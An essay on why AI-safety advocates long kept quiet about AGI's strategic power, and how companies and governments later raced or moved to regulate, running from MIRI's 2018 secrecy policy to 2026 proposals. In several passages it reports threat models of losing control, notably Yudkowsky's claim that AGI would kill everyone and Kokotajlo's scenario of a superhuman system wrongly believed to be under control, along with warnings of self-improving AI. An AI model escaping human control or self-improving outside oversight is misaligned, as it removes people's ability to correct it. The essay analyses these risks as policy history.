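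The policy may nevertheless have encouraged a broader habit of caution. This is an inference, and the announcement does not say so. MIRI's researchers were supposed to regard many ideas about AI safety as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and people used to that rule might well apply it to forecasts and political strategy too. If the policy did have this effect, it probably reinforced an existing habit. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that its earlier work on logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and the work involved no practical engineering.

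### Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky was reticent about technical work long before 2018. In 2009 LessWrong invited readers to submit questions for him, and one reader asked about governments. The reader expected AI to attract the attention of powerful organisations once AGI was almost ready, and thought they might steal the code and launch it before anyone had made it safe. The reader asked what Yudkowsky's institute was doing to prevent this.

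Other readers argued at length about the risk of theft. Some thought this fear was typical of cranks, and that the institute was more likely to fall behind the rest of the world than to have its work stolen. Others thought it would be surprising if nobody tried to spy on a project that could overthrow every existing power. One replied that governments would first have to believe in such a project, which they almost certainly would not. Another then asked whether the institute was pretending to be incompetent to avoid attack, or would at least have reason to.

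Yudkowsky answered thirty questions on video in January 2010, but not this one. Under the rules, he would ignore any question he did not want to answer, so he may have skipped it out of discretion, lack of interest or lack of time.

The answers he did give show why he kept technical work private. He said that if enough people understood how to build a safe AI, someone would use that knowledge to throw together a simpler, unsafe one that destroyed the world. The knowledge therefore had to stay within a small group with no defectors. He preferred not to discuss most of the progress he had made with his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff. He also feared that if AI safety became a popular cause and attracted billions of dollars, the money would mostly produce bad research that drowned out the sensible people. He ranked the military third among the likely builders of an unsafe AGI, after commercial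 firms and universities.

Yudkowsky came closer to discussing governments in a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, published as a transcript by Open Philanthropy (2014). The other participants were Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Muehlhauser said the group might disagree about whether people could work on AI safety in public, because someone would use the knowledge to build AGI. Yudkowsky agreed. He estimated that a tenth of the work on a safe AI would go into specifying its goals and the rest into building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. On that estimate, most of what MIRI learned about safety would also be knowledge about how to build AGI.

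Karnofsky expected people to cooperate once they recognised a technology as dangerous, and he thought it would not be hard to get powerful people to support caution if the technology had military implications. Yudkowsky brought up Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, but he thought a president would no longer take such a letter seriously, and he was not sure that an appeal to politicians "could be done at all, let alone productive". He thought recognised leaders in AI might get a hundred-million-dollar project if they said the country needed AI to fend off terrorists, but he was less confident that anyone could explain AI safety to politicians. In his view, governments could more or less understand the danger from biotechnology, but not from nanotechnology, and AI was "just beyond them".

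Yudkowsky objected that governments would not understand the danger. His remark about terrorists suggests that governments might fund AI without knowing how to make it safe, which is part of the worry about alerting them. But he did not say that they would race one another, or that anyone should hide AGI's power from them for that reason.

Yudkowsky did say something close to this in September 2021, in an online discussion with anonymous guests that was later released with redactions. A guest asked whether it would help to make the public afraid of AI research. Yudkowsky thought this could easily backfire. Opportunistic officials might turn the fear into an argument that "We must have Our AGI first so it will be Good", and he thought a government project would be much harder to improve than DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He also doubted whether people worried about AI should be "inviting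 more attention from natsec folks at all", meaning national security officials.

This is the only reason Yudkowsky gave on these occasions that concerns governments wanting AGI first. He gave it nearly three years after MIRI adopted its policy, so it is not evidence of why MIRI adopted it. He was also talking about the effects of public fear, not of explaining to a government what AGI could do for it. He did not rule out approaching officials, and imagined national security experts persuading their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it was as bad as launching a full nuclear attack. But he asked anyone thinking of trying this to talk to him at length first.

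He said much more about research. AI scientists earned status and higher salaries by publishing, he said, but publishing used up the time left before AGI arrived. In his view, announcing a result used up some of that time, a paper explaining the method used up more, and releasing the code or the finished model used up the most. He wanted laboratories to reward people for discoveries they kept secret, and to let small groups work without telling the rest of the company. He expected an idea known to 150 employees to leak. His concern about spies was theft. Once several intelligence services had copies of an AGI, he argued, one of them would eventually run it or pass it on to someone who did.

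### What the same people said in public

Many of the same people discussed AGI's strategic power openly. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser said he was starting a reading group on the nearly finished draft of *Superintelligence* for some MIRI workshop attendees, because he wanted technically gifted people to think about strategy. Shulman and Armstrong had already argued in print that an intelligence explosion could leave one state far ahead of the rest.

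In 2018, the year of MIRI's secrecy policy, the Foresight Institute held a workshop on AGI and the great powers. Two MIRI employees, Malo Bourgon and Rob Bensinger, took part, as did Shulman and Armstrong, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute. In the public white paper that followed, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues write that an AGI could confer "immense power" on whoever controlled it. They warn that if a country were even suspected of being close to AGI, its adversaries would have a strong incentive to stop it. They compare a race for AGI with the nuclear arms race and the space race, and conclude that it might be harder to manage than either. Anyone who believed that officials should not hear this argument would have had good reason to keep the paper private.

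Duettmann and colleagues also recommend telling governments more. They want to close the knowledge gap between the people who create AI and those who regulate it, such as the gap between the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. They suggest building a community of experts and decision-makers who trust one another, and making plans five to ten years before any struggle over AGI. They note that MIRI had responded to the White House science office's request for information for a report on the future of AI.

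Not everyone at the workshop necessarily approved of publicity. Armstrong was an author of the white paper, but Shulman, Bourgon and Bensinger were not, and people can attend a meeting without sharing all their views. The organisers hoped that such meetings would help prevent the unilateralist's curse within the field, so they had at least considered that one person's disclosure might do harm. But if there was an agreement to keep quiet about AGI's power, it did not stop members of the field from publishing a report on that subject.

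The paper also cites a 2017 survey by the researcher Seth Baum, who looked for every project in the world trying to build AGI and found 45. Few had military connections, and those that did were American academic projects with military funding. Baum saw no sign of a major strategic initiative by the US military. His findings fit the premise that states were not yet acting on the idea, although such a survey could easily miss a secret project.

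### The dispute over secret forecasts

Taylor's 2019 essay also started an argument about whether outsiders should believe a warning when they cannot see the evidence for it. Taylor thought people had incentives to exaggerate how soon AGI would arrive, and that secrecy protected their claims from scrutiny.

A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended some secrecy. Suppose a researcher expects AGI soon because two technologies would fit together neatly. If the researcher explains this, someone may combine them and bring AGI closer. The employee admitted that a researcher who stays silent may not learn that others have already tried the combination and found that it does not work. A private discussion might reveal the mistake, but it would include fewer people who could spot it.

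One commenter proposed a compromise in which researchers could publish their estimates, say roughly how much depended on technical reasons they would not share, and explain the rest, such as how often similar predictions had come true. The commenter argued that without good public discussion, safety researchers would be more likely to plan for the wrong future. They would also work out the same arguments separately, find it harder to coordinate, and lose credibility with other scientists. Besides, forecasts about AI are often wrong, and the less likely a secret argument is to be right, the less harm there is in revealing it.

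The participants disagreed more sharply about strategy. A critic of secrecy accepted that some technical details should stay private but thought it unwise to conceal strategic reasoning, because people who misunderstand the strategic situation are more likely to do something foolish. Countries often spy on each other partly to avoid misunderstandings that lead to needless arms races. The MIRI employee answered that a strategy can reveal technical facts. The United States justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, which did not make sense. By the employee's account, Soviet officials assumed it had a secret use and built a copy to be ready when they learned what that use was. If there had been one, they might have found it by considering what the Americans knew. The example also counts against secrecy, because Soviet officials built their shuttle in response to a secret that did not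 exist.

Another commenter worried that honest researchers who know something dangerous cannot prove the danger without revealing what they know, so a rule against believing them would punish them for being careful. The critic replied that these researchers could argue from historical cases, or show the evidence to someone both sides trusted, who could then vouch for it.

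## Later criticism, and what happened when governments noticed

By the end of 2021, several companies were openly saying that they meant to build AGI, and governments treated them much like any other technology firm. This puzzled the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen. In *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* (Gooen, 2021), he wrote that a firm with a large enough lead might be able to hack into government weapons systems, dominate vital parts of the economy and stop anyone else from building AGI. He would expect a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal to attract attention, but plans to build AGI met with "crickets". The idea was already fairly well known, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller seven years earlier.

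When a reader asked what official concern would look like, Gooen suggested that politicians would talk about AGI in public, intelligence officers would attend conferences and ask a lot of questions, and agencies would publish detailed scenarios and hire AGI specialists. He knew of almost no examples of this.

His readers offered several explanations. One, who worked in data science, had never met anyone outside the effective altruism movement who seriously believed that AI could take over the world within decades. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, thought that governments plan badly for distant possibilities and would pay attention as the technology came closer, as they had with nuclear energy and cyberweapons. David Manheim added that the law restricts how agencies can respond. The US Defense Department is not allowed to interfere publicly in domestic business, and the FBI can enforce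 only existing laws. An official might therefore take AGI very seriously without showing it.

Even so, the lack of reaction is evidence against the premise that advocates could start a race between states by what they said. The claim that AGI confers decisive power had been in bookshops for seven years without starting a visible race. The evidence is limited because governments can ignore a bestseller more easily than a briefing from their own scientists, and Gooen himself thought that official indifference could end quickly. The most likely explanation is that the claim had little effect as long as officials doubted that anyone could build AGI soon. If so, a working product would do more to start a race than an argument about what the winner would gain.

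### After ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an online critic urged a writer with a popular book about uncontrollable AI not to publish before talking to people in government and industry, most of whom still had no idea what was happening. The critic guessed that the largest training runs cost no more than $200 million, whereas even France could spend $50 billion and bring AGI much closer. The critic thought that countries that learned of the danger would probably conclude that China was building a bad AGI and that they had to build a safe one first. The writer replied that it was far too late to keep the idea quiet, and had probably been too late since *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

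Tomasik's friend had raised this worry nine years earlier, and some people who shared it soon abandoned it. In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum admitted having been slightly against talking to governments before ChatGPT, because governments that became interested in AGI might invest in it and hasten its arrival. The reception of ChatGPT and the race that followed changed the writer's mind completely, and talking to governments now seemed one of the best remaining options. The writer hoped for a "warning shot", a frightening failure that the world survived, and wanted officials to have treaties ready to sign when it came. The original worry still partly applied, because the race was between companies and governments could have made it worse by joining in.

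In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted whether people worried about AI should attract the attention of national security officials, but in March 2023 he asked governments to act in a TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023). Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the risk of extinction, answered "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to track every specialised chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

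Yudkowsky also tried to keep the article from encouraging a race. He wanted the United States to show China that it was not seeking an advantage, and he called anyone who talked of arms races a fool. He denied that AGI would give its first owner decisive power, arguing that the technology "can have no true owner" and would kill everyone. Governments would have no reason to race if they accepted all of this, but they might race if they accepted only that AGI was close and extremely powerful.

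MIRI itself changed course soon afterwards. In early 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The institute would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If that was not yet possible, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later.

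Bourgon gave several reasons. MIRI had already concluded in 2020 that the research programme it had kept secret since 2018 had largely failed, and it no longer expected anyone to learn how to make AI safe in time. OpenAI's latest models had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. Politicians and the public had also responded better than MIRI had predicted. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking those present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan was even less likely to.

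He wrote that an international ban had looked so hard to obtain and enforce that MIRI had put more hope in technical solutions. He did not say that MIRI had once feared a race between states and later stopped. By this account, MIRI had stayed away from governments mainly because it thought approaching them would be futile. It now describes AGI's power to legislators directly. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, its chief executive told Canadian MPs that, even leaving aside the risk of losing control, the technology would make all intellectual work "economically redundant".

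### The years before 2023

If talking to governments was right in 2023, it may have been right earlier, when there was more time to train experts and negotiate. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if a fairly weak AI causes a disaster and the world responds by stopping the race to superintelligence, that will probably be because people had already begun to worry. On this view, each year of silence leaves officials less able to respond to such a disaster by stopping the race.

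A former MIRI researcher has complained that the institute's wider circle underestimated outsiders. Since about 2017, the researcher had found that taxi drivers and academics in other fields grasped the danger easily, yet people in the community scorned proposals to work with them. The researcher suspected that this had led the community to plan more drastic actions than necessary, such as using a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building one. One of the people who run LessWrong denied that the subject was taboo, and agreed that outsiders could recognise the danger, but said that many who did had then gone to work on making AI more powerful.

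The best defence of the silence is that governments would have wasted the extra years. Manheim thought that if governments had reliable data that aliens would arrive in ten years, they would fight about it and commission studies. The White House did publish reports on AI in 2016 and 2017. One LessWrong writer found them a strange mixture of suggestions that AI might matter as much as mobile phones and that it might end life on Earth. The writer's main guess was that the officials had not really considered that what they wrote might be true, although they might also have played down the threat to avoid starting an arms race.

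This defence works better for treaties than for expertise. A treaty on AGI needs heads of government who believe in it, and in 2016 there were probably none. But a few dozen officials with time to study the subject would have been enough to build expertise, and the studies that Manheim joked about would have helped to train them.

### Whether the movement started the race

Other critics blame the same people for saying too much. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, they inspired the laboratories they now fear. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the movement, also invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and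 Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety several months before they helped found OpenAI. They signed it at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which Landau-Taylor says was created to popularise Yudkowsky's views on AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) makes much the same charge, that people who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions.

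Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leading figures in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, whether the campaign to raise awareness of AGI, which was then taking off, might speed up the research they opposed. Both knew the "arms race" argument and thought this outcome entirely plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would be larger. If this critic's memory is accurate after twelve years, MIRI's leadership had considered the objection to publicity and gone ahead anyway.

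He expects governments to repeat the pattern. If advocates persuade the United States that AI is too important to leave to private companies, he thinks the government will develop it for the military, as it has done with every powerful technology for a century. But he concedes that the prediction he remembers from 2013 was wrong in one respect. He and others had imagined safety researchers racing against credible foreign projects, but the actual race was between American companies seeking profit.

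LessWrong readers of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objected mainly to Landau-Taylor's argument that delay is useless because American institutions are getting worse. One replied that most people who want delay want it for technical research, which accumulates regardless of what happens to institutions. Another doubted that even a hundred more years would be enough to solve the technical problems. Neither addressed the charge that publicity made the race faster.

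The charge seemed to gain support in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Martina and Tong (2024) report in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commission stressed partnerships between government and industry but gave no specific investment strategy.

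The report mentions AGI only a handful of times in almost 800 pages. One commissioner told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report contains no evidence for this. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, a LessWrong post about the report, notes that it never uses "alignment" in the AI sense of making an AI's goals match what people want. The commission had adopted the claim about AGI's power without the alignment problem that advocates usually raise with it.

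In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said they had cried all day about the news because "we contributed to this". Others agreed that the effective altruism movement bore some responsibility through Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that the United States had to get it before China. The participants thought the essays had probably influenced the commission, and one doubted that he would have written them without the movement's ideas and the mentors he found there.

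A critic in the same discussion called the recommendation "a predictable result of your actions", since the movement had always told people that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful. Someone replied that a substantial fraction of the movement had refused to say this in public and had "strongly advocated against" saying it. This is one of the clearest statements that many people had kept quiet, although the respondent did not say whether they did so because of a race between states. The respondent thought their silence had been a mistake, because AI's power becomes obvious once it starts to arrive. Another participant compared the movement to the physicists of the 1930s, without whom nobody would have built the bomb. It is unclear whether better ethical norms among those physicists would have prevented it.

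The evidence that the movement helped start the race is much better for companies than for governments. Landau-Taylor can name the investors and the meetings, though he cannot show that nobody else would have funded the same work a little later. For the commission, the main evidence is that Aschenbrenner's essays were widely read in the months before it reported. Two commissioners answered questions about the proposal in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), and neither mentioned him. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said AGI was where everyone seemed to be heading. He had also told them to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time.

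When asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Chalmers had heard the same reasoning from cadets and staff at West Point fifteen years earlier.

The complaints about too much silence and too much publicity can both be right, because they concern different audiences. Investors and engineers heard early that AGI would be enormously powerful, and some of them set out to build it, while the officials who might have regulated them heard comparatively little.

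### Secrecy inside the laboratories

A further objection is that secrecy leaves a few people in control of AGI with nobody to check them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, came to this view after first thinking that openness in developing AGI would cause an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He explained his change of mind in AI Futures Project's 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

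Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to keep it secret for some months while using it to build something stronger. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. He thinks they would probably end up with a superhuman system that they wrongly believed was under control. If it really was under control, they could use it to take over the government. He once hoped that good people would build AGI first, but now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

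He also stopped believing that secrecy slows rivals down. He used to think announcing a milestone would make them race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can either way. He thinks the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public did not, much as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while it was kept secret from Congress.

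Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which companies would publish what their best internal systems can do and explain why they believe those systems are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The companies would keep the code and the trained model secret so that terrorists could not obtain them. He estimates that this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the safety arguments, although the same small group would still make the decisions.

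The best reply is that rivals may not be racing at full speed yet. Many of the commission's critics in 2024 believed that China was not racing for AGI at all, and that American behaviour might determine whether it began. If they were right, announcing a breakthrough could still start the race that Kokotajlo takes for granted. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also gives some reason for caution, because in it public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his new position.

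He changed his mind about the secrecy of AGI projects, but he does not discuss whether anyone should have told governments how valuable AGI would be to them. The two issues are connected, though, because people cannot ask for oversight of a project without explaining why it matters who controls it.

### What governments did

By 2025 people were openly making the strategic case to governments. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang wrote that states should treat a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival. They expected rivals to sabotage any such bid, and argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI partly because it would provoke sabotage.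 Perry World House and RAND published their papers on the AGI race that year.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) disagreed with the commission only about which model to follow. They thought American leadership in AGI was vital to national security but preferred something like the Apollo programme, which drew on the whole of society. None of these writers seems to have thought that officials were better off not knowing what AGI might do.

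A government that sees AGI as a source of power need not race for it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the United States and China might instead work together to keep it from everyone else. This would reduce the risk of accidents or misuse that comes with the technology spreading, but anyone who seized one of the few remaining systems might be impossible to dislodge.

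In the United States, early signs in 2025 pointed to rivalry with China. Axios reported that both parties wanted to outcompete China and that Congress and the Trump administration had little intention of regulating AI. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, called the timing "really quite helpful" because the administration was considering tighter export controls. The commission had made its recommendation two months before the release, but its members could now cite DeepSeek's model to support it.

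China proposed its own export controls in October 2026. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026), the draft covers 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict companies' deployment of certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

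One would expect these terms from a state that has valuable products and wants to keep some of them from a rival. A government convinced that AGI would decide who ruled the world would hardly let its companies keep giving models away. But advocates may have contributed indirectly to the rivalry. Participants in the 2024 forum discussion said many people in AI policy supported American export controls against China, and effective altruists had celebrated the controls as a success. Two participants thought such controls encourage an arms race. If China's draft is partly a response to American controls, a policy that advocates favoured may have done more to promote rivalry than anything they said about AGI's power.

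Britain took a different approach. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) reported that Andy Burnham had called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

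Here the influence of early writers on AI risk is easier to see. Chalmers, Shulman and Armstrong described an intelligence explosion that starts with an AI improving itself, which was not a common subject for prime ministers at the time. But their argument had been public for more than a decade without prompting such a response. Burnham's reason for acting now was that the tipping point might be near, which is a judgement about the systems companies are building. Those systems probably explain the timing, while the early writers supplied an account of what could go wrong. Other governments have yet to agree to the compact. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).
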